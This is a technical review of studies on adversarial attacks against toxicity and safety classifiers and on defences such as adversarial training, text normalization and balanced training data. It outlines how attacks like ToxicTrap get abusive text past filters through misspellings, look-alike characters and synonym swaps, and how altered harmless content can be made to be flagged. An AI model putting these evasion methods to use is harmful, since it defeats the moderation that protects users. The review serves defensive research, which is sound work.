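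OASIS has the same gap in its testing as MTTM. It altered only toxic text and reports no false-positive rate on altered harmless images. But its design may be less likely to teach the classifier that altered text is toxic, because Tesseract learns only which words are in a picture, not whether they are toxic. If BERT trained on the correct wording, as the description suggests, its new examples contained no trace of the alteration. If it trained on Tesseract's garbled readings instead, it could have learned that garbled text is toxic.

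### Undoing the alteration first

Both papers propose that future work add a step before classification to detect altered input and either filter it out or reverse the alteration. Reversing the alteration is a form of text normalization, which converts unusual spellings and characters to a standard form. The classifier then receives something close to the original message, and harmless text goes through the same process as toxic text.

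Commercial services seem to do some of this already. Baidu and Huawei missed no abusive messages whose words had been broken up by spaces, while Perspective missed 68.2%. Huawei missed only 2.2% of messages with added symbols but 56.2% of those with added letters, as one would expect if its software strips out symbols. The MTTM paper also cites a Baidu patent that describes removing unusual characters.

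In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) measured how much normalization helped a Polish safety classifier that had not been retrained. Six kinds of alteration lowered its average F1 score from 0.496 to 0.405, and normalization raised it to 0.473. With normalization, the alterations changed 3.0% of predictions instead of 8.7%. Normalization fully reversed the effect of look-alike characters but recovered only about half of the loss from heavy combinations of alterations.

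As Górski and colleagues acknowledge, they wrote the rules to undo alterations they had made themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against someone trying to get around it. The test also couldn't measure false positives, because all 520 messages were harmful. Normalization can cause false positives, for example by turning the digits in a harmless product code into letters that spell an insult. The researchers tried to prevent such errors by leaving numbers, web addresses and email addresses unchanged.

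Developers who combine normalization with retraining should probably not normalize the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, reports that normalization worked well on incoming text but, when applied to the training data, removed the altered examples that the model was supposed to learn from.

Fixed rules also can't reverse every alteration. A sound-alike may itself be a real word, and an abbreviation can stand for several things, so software has to work out the writer's meaning from context. Lee and colleagues trained language models to restore neutral Korean sentences that had been altered. All the open models improved with training, but GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model, restored the sentences best.

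## Training against one attack or several: the ToxicTrap experiment

ToxicTrap is a family of automatic attacks that make small changes to toxic text until a classifier labels it harmless. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023), Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues used it at Amazon Web Services to retrain classifiers and then attacked the retrained classifiers. Wang and colleagues skipped this second step in the MTTM experiment.

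Training a classifier of abusive tweets on one attack cut that attack's success rate from 72.2% to 11.2%. Training it on five other attacks instead cut the rate to 6.1%. The paper presents this as robustness to "unseen" attacks, but the five attacks covered every kind of change that the "unseen" attack makes. The five-attack model also performed clearly worse on unaltered tweets.

### The four parts of a text attack

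An attack in this sense is a program that tries many altered versions of a text on a classifier. According to *TextAttack* (2020), which describes the software that Bespalov and colleagues used, it has four parts:

- **A goal**, which defines success. ToxicTrap succeeds when a text that the classifier had correctly labelled toxic gets the label "harmless".
- **Transformations**, the changes that the program may make, such as misspelling a word or replacing it with a synonym.
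- **Constraints**, which reject versions that differ too much from the original. ToxicTrap limits the share of words changed, requires a replacement to be the same part of speech, and uses a language model to check that the meaning stays close.
- **A search method**, which decides which versions to try and in what order.

The transformations and constraints together define the search space. For a text $x$, a set of transformations $T$ and constraints $C_1, C_2, \dots$, it is

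$$S(x) = \{\,t(x) : t \in T \text{ and } C_j(x, t(x)) \text{ holds for every } j\,\}$$

The search method then looks in $S(x)$ for a version that meets the goal. It can't try every version, because a ten-word tweet with five possible replacements for each word has about 60 million before the constraints remove any. ToxicTrap therefore estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's score, by deleting the word or blanking it out, and changes the most important words first. The search took an average of 48 queries per tweet on the original classifier.

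Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, argue that researchers should distinguish the search space from the search method when comparing attacks. If both change at once, researchers cannot tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better search or from looser rules about what counts as a valid alteration. The distinction also matters for defences, because a classifier may withstand a new search method that uses familiar kinds of alteration but still fail on a new kind.

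### One attack or five

The tweet classifier was a version of BERT that labels tweets as harmless, offensive or hateful. Bespalov and colleagues retrained it in two ways. In single-attack training, they added tweets altered by one version of ToxicTrap. In multiple-attack training, they used five older attacks (A2T, TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug and TextBugger), adapted to the same goal as ToxicTrap. They then ran ToxicTrap against each retrained model.

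The table also includes two classifiers of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, trained on a dataset from Google and Jigsaw. One labels comments as toxic or harmless, and the other assigns several labels, such as insult and threat. Recall and F1 are measured on unaltered text and averaged over the classes or labels.

| Classifier | Attacks used in training | Attack success rate | Recall | F1 |
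|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | None | 72.2% | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Tweets | ToxicTrap, ranking words by deletion | 22.0% | 0.719 | 0.740 |
| Tweets | ToxicTrap, ranking words by blanking | 11.2% | 0.723 | 0.738 |
| Tweets | Five older attacks | 6.1% | 0.641 | 0.685 |
| Jigsaw, two classes | None | 99.3% | 0.794 | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw, two classes | ToxicTrap, ranking words by blanking | 60.3% | 0.811 | 0.823 |
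| Jigsaw, several labels | None | 98.8% | 0.515 | 0.587 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | ToxicTrap, ranking words by blanking | 71.7% | 0.535 | 0.594 |

The main text attributes the 11.2% result to a test attack that ranks words by blanking, as in training, but the appendix attributes it to one that ranks them by deletion. If the appendix is right, the 11.2% should be compared with the five-attack model's 8.3% against deletion ranking, and the advantage of the broader training shrinks from about five percentage points to three. Either way, both training methods prevented most of the attack's successes on tweets.

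This was a re-attack, run against the retrained model, so it is much stronger evidence than a result on a fixed test set. Like Si and colleagues, Yoo and Qi (2021) found a large gap between the two tests in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. After training on examples from the A2T attack, their film review classifier correctly classified 94% of the altered reviews that TextFooler had generated against the original model. But when they ran TextFooler against the retrained model, 66% of its attempts succeeded.

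The attacks that still succeeded against the tweet classifier needed an average of 78 queries after it was trained against five attacks, up from 48 for the original model, and changed an average of 33% of the words, up from 19%. Both shares are above the paper's stated limit of one word in ten, perhaps because a single change already exceeds it in a very short tweet. A tweet with a third of its words changed may no longer be toxic. The researchers report no human ratings of the altered tweets, and excluding those that had become harmless might lower the success rates further.

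### The price of broader training

Training against a single attack did almost no harm to performance on unaltered tweets, and recall and F1 rose by about one percentage point. Training against five attacks lowered recall on these tweets from 0.710 to 0.641 and F1 from 0.730 to 0.685. The paper describes this as performing "slightly" worse, which seems to understate a seven-point drop in recall.

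How much the loss matters depends on which tweets the model got wrong. The recall figure is an average over three classes, so a fall of 6.9 points means that the recalls of the three classes fell by 20.7 points in total. The paper doesn't give them separately. If no class improved, the possibilities range widely:

- If the whole loss was on hateful tweets, the model mislabelled about 30 more of the 145 in the test set. It may have called many of them offensive, in which case a moderation service would still catch them.
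- If it was on offensive tweets, the model mislabelled about 390 more of 1,897, and any that it called harmless would get through.
- If it was on harmless tweets, the false-positive rate rose by 20.7 points, which would be disastrous on a service where most messages are harmless.

The first possibility may be the most likely, since hateful tweets are rare and easy to confuse with offensive ones. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier's scores rank items regardless of the threshold, fell only slightly, from 0.935 to 0.932. The developers might therefore recover some of the lost recall by adjusting the thresholds, but the paper doesn't test this.

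The loss also affects the comparison between the two kinds of training, because the attack success rate excludes toxic tweets that a model misses even when they are unaltered. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that counts them, and the published figures are enough to estimate it for the original classifier. The classifier caught about 1,973 of the 2,042 toxic test tweets when they were unaltered. The attack hid 72.2% of those 1,973, so the classifier still caught about 548, or 27% of all the toxic tweets.

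If both retrained models also caught 1,973 unaltered toxic tweets, the single-attack model would catch about 1,753 (86%) under attack and the five-attack model about 1,853 (91%). But the five-attack model would lose this advantage if it missed 107 more unaltered toxic tweets than the single-attack model. About a quarter of its lost recall would account for those misses, if that quarter consisted of offensive tweets that it labelled harmless. Both kinds of adversarial training clearly beat none, but the results don't establish that training on five attacks is better than training on one.

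The results also don't show whether variety was responsible for the lower attack success rate. In the published procedure, each attack contributes altered examples up to the same share of the training data, so five attacks can add five times as many as one. The researchers attribute the worse performance on unaltered text to this larger number. Adding more altered examples doesn't always improve robustness either. Yoo and Qi tried different amounts on film reviews and got the most robust model by attacking only 20% of the training data. A third model, trained on five times as many altered examples from a single attack, would have helped separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

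All the altered examples in training were toxic, as in MTTM, and toxic tweets already made up over 80% of the original training data. These classifiers, too, may therefore have learned to treat alteration as a sign of toxicity. The researchers didn't test them on altered harmless tweets.

### Smaller gains on Wikipedia comments

Single-attack training helped much less on the two Jigsaw tasks. The attack still succeeded in 60.3% of attempts on the two-class model and 71.7% on the model with several labels, even though both models had trained on it.

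The original two-class model also missed about 40% of toxic comments before any alteration. Counting those misses, it would catch fewer than 1% of toxic comments under attack. The average recall after training implies that the trained model caught a little over 60% of unaltered toxic comments, so it would catch about 25% under attack. That is a large improvement, but the model would still miss most toxic comments under attack.

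Adversarial training again did little harm to performance on unaltered comments. For the two-class model, average recall rose by 1.7 points while F1 stayed the same. Average precision across thresholds fell from 0.749 to 0.733. The model probably flagged slightly more comments, both toxic and non-toxic.

The paper doesn't explain why training worked so much better on tweets. One possible reason is that the tweets came from a search for words on a list of hate speech terms. The same insults would then recur in training and testing, and a modest number of altered examples could cover many of their disguised forms. Another possible reason is that Wikipedia comments are longer. ToxicTrap limits the proportion of words changed, so it can change more words in a long comment and has more ways to succeed.

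The researchers don't report a model trained on five attacks for either Jigsaw task. Their evidence for training on several attacks therefore comes entirely from the tweets, where training on one attack had already removed most of the vulnerability.

### How new was the "unseen" attack?

ToxicTrap was unseen in the sense that none of the five-attack model's training examples came from it, but the five attacks used in training had similar parts. The table compares the changes each attack makes and how it ranks words.

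| Attack | Misspellings | Look-alike characters | Synonyms from word vectors | Synonyms from a thesaurus | Ranks words by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (training) | No | No | Yes | No | Gradient |
| TextFooler (training) | No | No | Yes | No | Deletion |
| PWWS (training) | No | No | No | Yes | Weighted blanking |
| DeepWordBug (training) | Yes | No | No | No | Deletion |
| TextBugger (training) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Deletion |
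| **ToxicTrap (test)** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **Deletion or blanking** |

Word vectors represent words as lists of numbers, so a program can look for synonyms among a word's nearest neighbours. The gradient method uses the model's internal numbers to calculate how strongly each word affects the model's error.

TextBugger alone covers every kind of change in ToxicTrap. It has fewer candidate synonyms for each word, but A2T takes its synonyms from the same source and has as many candidates as ToxicTrap. The training attacks also include ToxicTrap's main constraints. Only the combination of these was new, such as a misspelling and one of the more distant synonyms in the same tweet.

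ToxicTrap's search method was also hardly new. Like the five training attacks, it changes words one at a time, starting with the most important. Three of those five rank words by deletion, so when ToxicTrap did the same, with a success rate of 8.3%, it used only techniques already present in the training attacks. Ranking words by blanking them is only slightly different. PWWS already combines blanking with another measure, and Yoo and colleagues credit the blanking method to the original version of DeepWordBug.

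Bespalov and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that an unseen attack may share patterns with the attacks used in training. That is probably right, but it makes "unseen" a misleading label. The experiment provides evidence of robustness to a slightly different search through familiar transformations, but no evidence about new kinds of transformation.

### Tests that would have been harder

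A different search method would have tested the retrained models better, even with the same transformations. On the original tweet classifier, the researchers tried beam search, which keeps several promising versions of a text at each step instead of one. It succeeded in 90.1% of attempts, compared with 72.2% for the standard search, but took about nine times as many queries. They don't report using beam search against the retrained models, so an attacker willing to make more queries could well succeed more than 6.1% of the time.

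Yoo and Qi found that an attack with looser constraints can also defeat a retrained model. They trained on A2T and tested on TextFooler, which draws synonyms from the same word vectors but allows less similar replacements. On long film reviews, training cut A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7% and TextFooler's from 85.0% to 66.0%. On short reviews, TextFooler's rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%, and on business reviews it rose slightly. The ToxicTrap experiment was an easier test, because some of its training attacks had much looser constraints than the test attack.

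To test the model on a new kind of change, the researchers could have trained it only on the three attacks that replace words and tested it on DeepWordBug, which only misspells them. The appendix describes leaving out one attack at a time but gives no results. Leaving out a single attack would also be a weak test for most of the five, because the remaining attacks make similar changes. Without TextFooler, for instance, the model would still train on synonyms from A2T and TextBugger.

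Results on spam suggest that the distinction matters in practice. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on two kinds of alteration. It resisted similar kinds almost completely, but on look-alike characters it did 19.8 percentage points worse than a model that had trained on them.

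## Adding harmless altered examples as well: TaeBench

The MTTM and ToxicTrap experiments added only altered toxic text to the training data, and neither tested the retrained classifiers on altered harmless text. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) trained and tested classifiers on altered harmless text too. Training Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on altered toxic text reduced its miss rate on such text from 54.3% to 23.3%, but raised its false-positive rate on altered harmless text from 1.6% to 23.0%. Giving altered harmless text equal weight in training lowered that false-positive rate to 4.0% and left the miss rate at 22.9%.

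This is the clearest evidence so far that training only on altered toxic text can make a classifier flag harmless text because it has been altered, and that developers can correct much of the problem with little effort. However, the false-positive rates for Detoxify seem to come from only 126 tweets.

### Altered text that was no longer toxic

The researchers ran 25 versions of six attacks against three classifiers of comments and tweets. They collected 936,742 altered texts that had started out toxic and that a classifier now labelled harmless. About two thirds of these came from ToxicTrap.

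The classifier was sometimes right, since human annotators judged about 11% of a random sample of the altered examples to be no longer toxic. One attack had changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks". Attacks that use word vectors to find synonyms can make such mistakes because opposites appear in similar contexts and therefore have similar vectors.

Wrong labels like these spoil both training and test data, as with the paraphrases that Achara and Chhabra checked. A service with a narrower definition of toxicity would probably find more than 11% of the examples invalid, because the annotators' guidelines counted even a non-explicit question about sex as toxic.

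Zhu and colleagues removed poor examples in four steps. After each step, annotators rated about 200 of the remaining texts.

| Step | Examples left | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove poor grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove text that is no longer toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

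The last step produced the entire increase in the share of toxic texts, from 88.5% to 94.2%. It kept only texts classified as toxic by both Mistral 7B, a general language model, and a version of the classifier ToxiGen-RoBERTa that the researchers had trained on human ratings. With samples of about 200, the increase is barely statistically significant.

If the ratings are accurate, this step removed about 33,000 texts that were no longer toxic, but also about 104,000 that still were. The discarded toxic texts were probably the less blatant ones, since at least one of the two models had not recognized them as toxic. This may be why OpenAI's moderation service missed 24.1% of the original toxic comments but only 21.7% of the altered ones left after filtering.

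### Harmless text altered until a model flags it

The researchers called the filtered set TaeBench. They then ran the attacks in reverse, starting with text that was harmless and that the classifier $F$ had labelled harmless. The search succeeded when it found an altered version $x'$ of a text $x$ such that

$$F(x) = \text{harmless} \quad\text{and}\quad F(x') \neq \text{harmless}$$

This produced 102,667 examples, of which only 4,193 remained after filtering. The last filtering step removed 90% of the 40,386 texts that reached it, presumably in part because many of the alterations had introduced a real insult. Adding the remaining examples to TaeBench gives TaeBench+. The paper reports no human ratings for the harmless examples, so it is unclear how many of them are really harmless.

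The MTTM experiment did not test classifiers on altered harmless text, which a classifier will wrongly flag if it treats odd spelling as a sign of toxicity. TaeBench tested four existing systems on both toxic and harmless altered text. Each cell gives the rate on altered comments, then on altered tweets.

| System | Altered toxic text missed | Altered harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, as published | 36.2%, 36.1% | 81.3%, 2.4% |
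| OpenAI moderation service | 21.7%, 36.4% | 33.4%, 2.4% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 77.2%, 67.4% | 3.5%, 3.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails (Nvidia) with GPT-3.5 | 8.9%, 7.3% | 60.3%, 49.6% |

NeMo Guardrails had by far the lowest miss rates, but it flagged at least half of the altered harmless text. Llama Guard rarely flagged harmless text but missed most of the toxic text. All four systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence about current products.

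### Five ways to train two classifiers

Zhu and colleagues trained Detoxify and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 1.48 million unaltered comments from the Jigsaw dataset. They trained one version of each on these comments alone and four more with altered comments added:

- **Unfiltered toxic:** a random sample of the raw altered toxic text, the same size as the filtered set.
- **Filtered toxic:** the 197,734 altered toxic comments in TaeBench's training data.
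- **Filtered toxic and harmless:** the same comments plus about 1,510 altered harmless ones, from TaeBench+.
- **Balanced:** the same again, but with the harmless examples repeated until they matched the toxic ones in number.

Without balancing, over 99% of the altered training examples were toxic, so alteration was still an almost perfect sign of toxicity. Balancing lowered that share to 50% by including each harmless example about 131 times on average. This repetition makes errors on the harmless examples count for more in training, but it doesn't add new words or new kinds of harmless text.

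In the table, F1 is measured on unaltered comments, and the other two columns give error rates on altered text.

| Classifier | Altered text in training | F1 | Toxic text missed | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 81.4% | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| DistilBERT | Unfiltered toxic | 79.2% | 16.6% | 76.3% |
| DistilBERT | Filtered toxic | 80.4% | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| DistilBERT | Filtered toxic and harmless | 81.9% | 12.7% | 65.5% |
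| DistilBERT | Balanced | 82.0% | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| Detoxify | None | 84.0% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Detoxify | Unfiltered toxic | 82.6% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Detoxify | Filtered toxic | 82.8% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Detoxify | Filtered toxic and harmless | 83.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Detoxify | Balanced | 82.4% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Training on filtered toxic text raised the false-positive rate on altered harmless text by about 19 percentage points for DistilBERT and 21 for Detoxify. F1 on unaltered comments fell by only about one point. A developer who tested only on unaltered text and altered toxic text, as the MTTM researchers did, would have seen almost no downside to the retraining.

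Adding the harmless examples without repeating them helped Detoxify only slightly. Balancing removed most of its extra false positives and hardly changed its miss rate. If Detoxify had been catching altered toxic text mainly by flagging anything altered, the miss rate should have gone back up. So most of its improvement on toxic text doesn't seem to have depended on that shortcut.

Balancing involved more of a trade-off for DistilBERT. Compared with the unbalanced TaeBench+ version, the share of harmless text it flagged was 12.5 percentage points lower, but the share of toxic text it missed was 3.6 points higher. The balanced version still flagged over half of the altered harmless comments, only slightly less than before any retraining.

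Balanced training changed F1 on unaltered comments only slightly, lowering Detoxify's by 1.7 points and raising DistilBERT's by 0.7. But the paper doesn't report the false-positive rate on these comments, which would matter most on a service where nearly everything is harmless.

### Results from 126 tweets

The paper's caption implies that the false-positive rates for both classifiers come from the 1,575 altered harmless comments in the test data. That can't be right for Detoxify, because no whole number of errors out of 1,575 gives the paper's exact figures of 23.02% or 3.97%. All five of Detoxify's rates match whole numbers of errors out of the 126 altered harmless tweets. If the rates come from those tweets, Detoxify flagged 2 of them before retraining, 29 after training on filtered toxic text and 5 after balanced training.

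These differences are still too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0% to 6% for 2 errors, 17% to 31% for 29, and 2% to 9% for 5. But the results may not carry over to comments. The published version of Detoxify flagged 2.4% of the altered harmless tweets and 81.3% of the altered harmless comments, so a retrained version that flagged 4.0% of the tweets could flag a far larger share of the comments. DistilBERT's rates do fit the 1,575 comments, and its false-positive rate remained high.

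### Filtering made little difference to training

Compared with training on unfiltered text, training on text that passed the four filtering steps lowered DistilBERT's miss rate by 2.0 percentage points and its false-positive rate by 1.3 points. For Detoxify, filtering raised the miss rate by 0.3 points and prevented one false positive among the 126 tweets. Nearly all of the reduction in misses came from adding altered toxic text, whether or not it was filtered.

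Even DistilBERT's small gain may not be due to more accurate labels. About half of the raw examples were duplicates, so the filtered set contained more distinct text. The test examples also passed through the same filters, which favours a classifier trained on filtered data. The paper reports only one result for each version, so a two-point difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

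The small benefit is unsurprising, since the filters only reduced the share of wrong labels from about 11% to 6%. The filters probably matter more for testing. If 6% of the "toxic" test examples are harmless, a perfect classifier would have a miss rate of 6%. NeMo Guardrails' miss rates of 7% to 9% are therefore close to the best meaningful score.

### A test made of other models' mistakes

Every altered text in the test set had already fooled a classifier into labeling a toxic text harmless or a harmless text toxic, so the set was not typical of altered text. The classifiers that the researchers attacked with comments were DistilBERT models, which helps explain why DistilBERT did so badly before retraining.

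Before balanced training, DistilBERT did worse than chance on the altered texts, with a balanced accuracy of 34.3%. Reversing all of its answers would have given 65.7%, slightly better than the 65.4% it reached after balanced training. DistilBERT may have learned to read altered text better, or it may partly have learned to reverse its original answers on such text. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Detoxify's results are more convincing evidence of better reading, because its balanced accuracy rose from 72.1% to 86.6%, which it could not have achieved by reversing its original answers.

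For the same reason, the false-positive rates don't describe ordinary traffic. A rate of 53% doesn't mean that DistilBERT would flag half of all harmless comments with typing errors. The attacks used far more computing time on harmless text than on toxic text and found only about a ninth as many examples, which suggests that most harmless comments are hard to alter in a way that gets them flagged.

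A more representative test would alter toxic and harmless text by the same procedure and keep all the results, whether or not they fooled a detector. In *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) altered both kinds of text in the same nine ways so that detectors couldn't use alteration as a shortcut. But they kept only the examples that fooled a detector.

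Zhu and colleagues also describe their retrained classifiers as more robust to "unseen attacks", but the paper doesn't report testing them on any attack that was left out of training. It also doesn't report attacking the classifiers again after retraining. The test examples weren't in the training data, but they came from the same collection of attacks.

### Other tests on altered harmless text

Some classifiers wrongly flag more harmless messages when the writing is unusual, even without retraining. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese messages in their original form and with some characters split into parts or replaced with similar-looking symbols. People could identify 99% of the altered characters when they saw them individually. The alterations raised the models' miss rate by 6.1 percentage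 points and their false-positive rate by 4.7 points.

The false-positive rate rose by about the same amount whether the researchers altered the words that mattered for the judgement (5.1 points) or only the words around them (4.8 points). We would expect this if strange-looking text itself made the models more likely to answer "harmful". But the rate includes messages too ambiguous to label, so some of the extra flags may be defensible.

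Training on even a few altered examples, if they are all toxic, can make a model flag much more harmless text. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10 altered examples, apparently all toxic. Its detection rates on three kinds of altered toxic text rose from 51–73% to 95–99%, but the share of harmless text it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%. The harmless test messages seem to have been unaltered, so the model had become more likely to flag text in general. Using 40 examples instead of 10 didn't help.

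The model flagged much less harmless text when it was given examples in its instructions instead of being retrained. With ten examples of each kind of alteration, GPT-4o-mini detected between 87% and 92% of the altered toxic text and flagged 4.0% of the harmless text. In both experiments, however, human reviewers found that the model often misunderstood the altered messages it flagged.

Training on both harmful and harmless altered text doesn't always work as well as it did for Detoxify. Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro on slightly more altered harmless requests than altered harmful ones, yet it was still more likely to flag harmless requests when they were altered. Its false-positive rate was highest, at 26.2%, for Russian text typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language, which people often do by accident.

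Changing the mix of training examples mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. One adjustment lowered the false-positive rate on wrong-keyboard text from 35.8% to 26.2% but raised the miss rate from 6.1% to 12.5%. A later round of training to reduce false positives lowered the rate to 22.2%, but the model then missed more altered harmful requests, and the developers decided not to use that version. None of the mixtures they tried improved both error rates. The model has only 0.6 billion parameters, and a larger one might be able to improve both.

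Attackers can also cause false positives on altered content deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made invisible changes to harmless images that caused safety classifiers to flag them. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time across four classifiers, even though the researchers didn't know what text users would send with the images. Someone could post such images online so that people who reuse them have their requests blocked. The false-positive rate on adversarially selected content is the relevant measure against such an attacker, even though it greatly overstates the errors in ordinary traffic.

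## The same method on two datasets: a large clean cost and almost none

In the text experiments so far, retraining on altered examples usually did little harm to performance on clean text, with ToxicTrap's five-attack training as the main exception. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) found a larger drop in clean accuracy, but on only one of two datasets. Augmentation lowered it by 6.1 and 10.9 percentage points for two classifiers of online comments, but didn't lower it for the same two models on machine-written statements.

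They attribute the difference to how the classifiers work internally. The small share of toxic comments in the test set may be a simpler explanation. Only 7.9% are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score about 92%, higher than either augmented model.

### Two models, two datasets, three defences

The models were BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design. The comments come from a dataset that Jigsaw released for a 2019 competition. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe them as Wikipedia comments, but Jigsaw says they came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. The comments appeared on about 50 English-language news sites, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*. The statements come from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 274,186 short toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups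 that GPT-3 wrote.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked each classifier with projected gradient descent, which works on the word vectors inside the model, called embeddings. It calculates which small change to these vectors would most increase the model's error, makes part of that change, and repeats. The attack can push a toxic comment towards "harmless" or a harmless comment towards "toxic", and both count as successes.

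They then compared three defences. The first, augmentation, trained the model on three clean examples for each adversarial one. The second, gradient-based adversarial training, altered the embeddings in a single step during training. The third switched off two attention heads, small components of the model, without retraining.

| Defence | Jigsaw comments | ToxiGen statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy on adversarial examples close to 0%, because all of them had fooled the model | The same |
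| Augmentation | Clean accuracy 6.1 and 10.9 points lower | No clean cost, and the best results on adversarial examples |
| Gradient-based training | Collapsed | Less effective than augmentation |
| Two heads switched off | Accuracy on adversarial examples 65.7% (BERT) and 75.1% (RoBERTa) | Accuracy on adversarial examples 24.0% (BERT) and 32.0% (RoBERTa) |

Even on ToxiGen, the retrained classifiers still misclassified most adversarial examples. In a published log of ten rounds of retraining, clean accuracy stayed at about 83% for BERT and 87% for RoBERTa, while accuracy on adversarial examples peaked at 35.0% and 38.7%. The log marks the round with the highest adversarial accuracy as the best, and choosing a round by its test score makes the result look slightly better than it would on new examples.

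The drop in performance on clean Jigsaw text is large compared with that in other work. When Si and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data of film-review and news classifiers, clean accuracy never fell by more than two points. They attribute such losses to the difference between adversarial examples and ordinary text.

### Most of the adversarial comments were false alarms

The attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times on a set of comments that included only 583 toxic ones. If each comment contributed at most one success, then in at least 4,443 of the successes (88%) the attack got BERT to flag a harmless comment.

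Somebody trying to get abuse past a filter wants toxic comments to be classified as harmless. But overall accuracy on these examples mostly measures how well a defence prevents false alarms on altered harmless comments, so a defence could score 88% while missing every altered toxic comment.

Switching off two heads seems to come close to doing this. Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured its effects on test sets with five different shares of toxic text, from 10% to 90%. If $r$ is the toxic share, $m$ the rise in the miss rate on clean toxic text and $f$ the rise in the false-positive rate on clean harmless text, the loss in clean accuracy is

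$$\text{clean cost} = r\,m + (1-r)\,f$$

This is linear in $r$, and the published results lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to 0% and 100% toxic text gives a separate estimate for each class. The same calculation works for the adversarial examples. The table gives the estimates in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Clean toxic text: change in miss rate | Clean harmless text: change in false-positive rate | Altered toxic text: gain in accuracy | Altered harmless text: gain in accuracy |
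|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | +21 | −1 | 0 | 74 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | +41 | −2 | 0 | 97 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +2 | −1 | 14 | 34 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | −2 | +3 | 40 | 26 |

On Jigsaw, switching off the heads corrected almost none of the toxic comments that the attack had hidden. It corrected most of the false alarms, but it also made the classifier miss many more unaltered toxic comments. If 11.6% of BERT's adversarial examples were originally toxic, the most that the count of successes (583 out of 5,026) allows, the estimates imply an overall accuracy of about 65%, close to the measured 65.7%.

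Switching off these heads is much like raising the threshold for flagging a comment. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe the heads as selective detectors of the toxic class, so it makes sense that a classifier without them flags less. The natural comparison would be the original classifier with its threshold raised until it missed equally many clean toxic comments. If raising the threshold also prevented most of the false alarms, switching off heads would have little advantage over it.

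The results were better on ToxiGen. Removing the heads from RoBERTa corrected its classification of about 40% of the altered toxic statements and barely changed the error rates on clean text.

### How accuracy hides a loss of this size

Accuracy on Jigsaw barely reflected the extra misses. In the natural mix, 79 of every 1,000 comments are toxic and the rest are harmless. Without its two heads, RoBERTa would miss about 33 more of the toxic comments, or about two fifths of them. But it would also wrongly flag about 23 fewer harmless comments, so its accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

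Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, is an even clearer example from the same study. It classified 90.5% of the original Jigsaw comments correctly but recognized only about 6.5% of the toxic ones. Its definition of unsafe content doesn't cover comments that are only rude, so it labeled nearly everything harmless, which was usually correct.

More misses alone could lower clean accuracy by at most 7.9 points, and only if the classifier had caught every toxic comment before augmentation and none afterwards. The model that lost 10.9 points must therefore have flagged more harmless comments too, raising its false-positive rate by at least 3.3 points. The 6.1-point loss could consist of misses, false positives or both.

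One possibility is that augmentation made the classifiers more willing to flag text on both datasets. Suppose it raised the false-positive rate by $s$ percentage points and lowered the miss rate by the same amount. The change in accuracy would be

$$\Delta = r\,s - (1-r)\,s = (2r-1)\,s$$

On a balanced test set, where $r = 0.5$, the two effects cancel and accuracy stays the same. At $r = 0.079$, accuracy falls by $0.842s$, so a shift of 7 points would lower accuracy on Jigsaw by about 6 points, and a shift of 13 would lower it by about 11. Neither shift would lower accuracy on ToxiGen, which is almost exactly half toxic.

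This arithmetic doesn't show that such a shift took place. The shift would be a little surprising if most of the altered training examples were harmless comments labeled "harmless", as in the attack pool, because training on those should make a classifier flag less. But the arithmetic does show that the models could have changed in the same way on both datasets, even though performance on clean data dropped a lot on Jigsaw and not at all on ToxiGen. Separate miss rates and false-positive rates would show whether they did.

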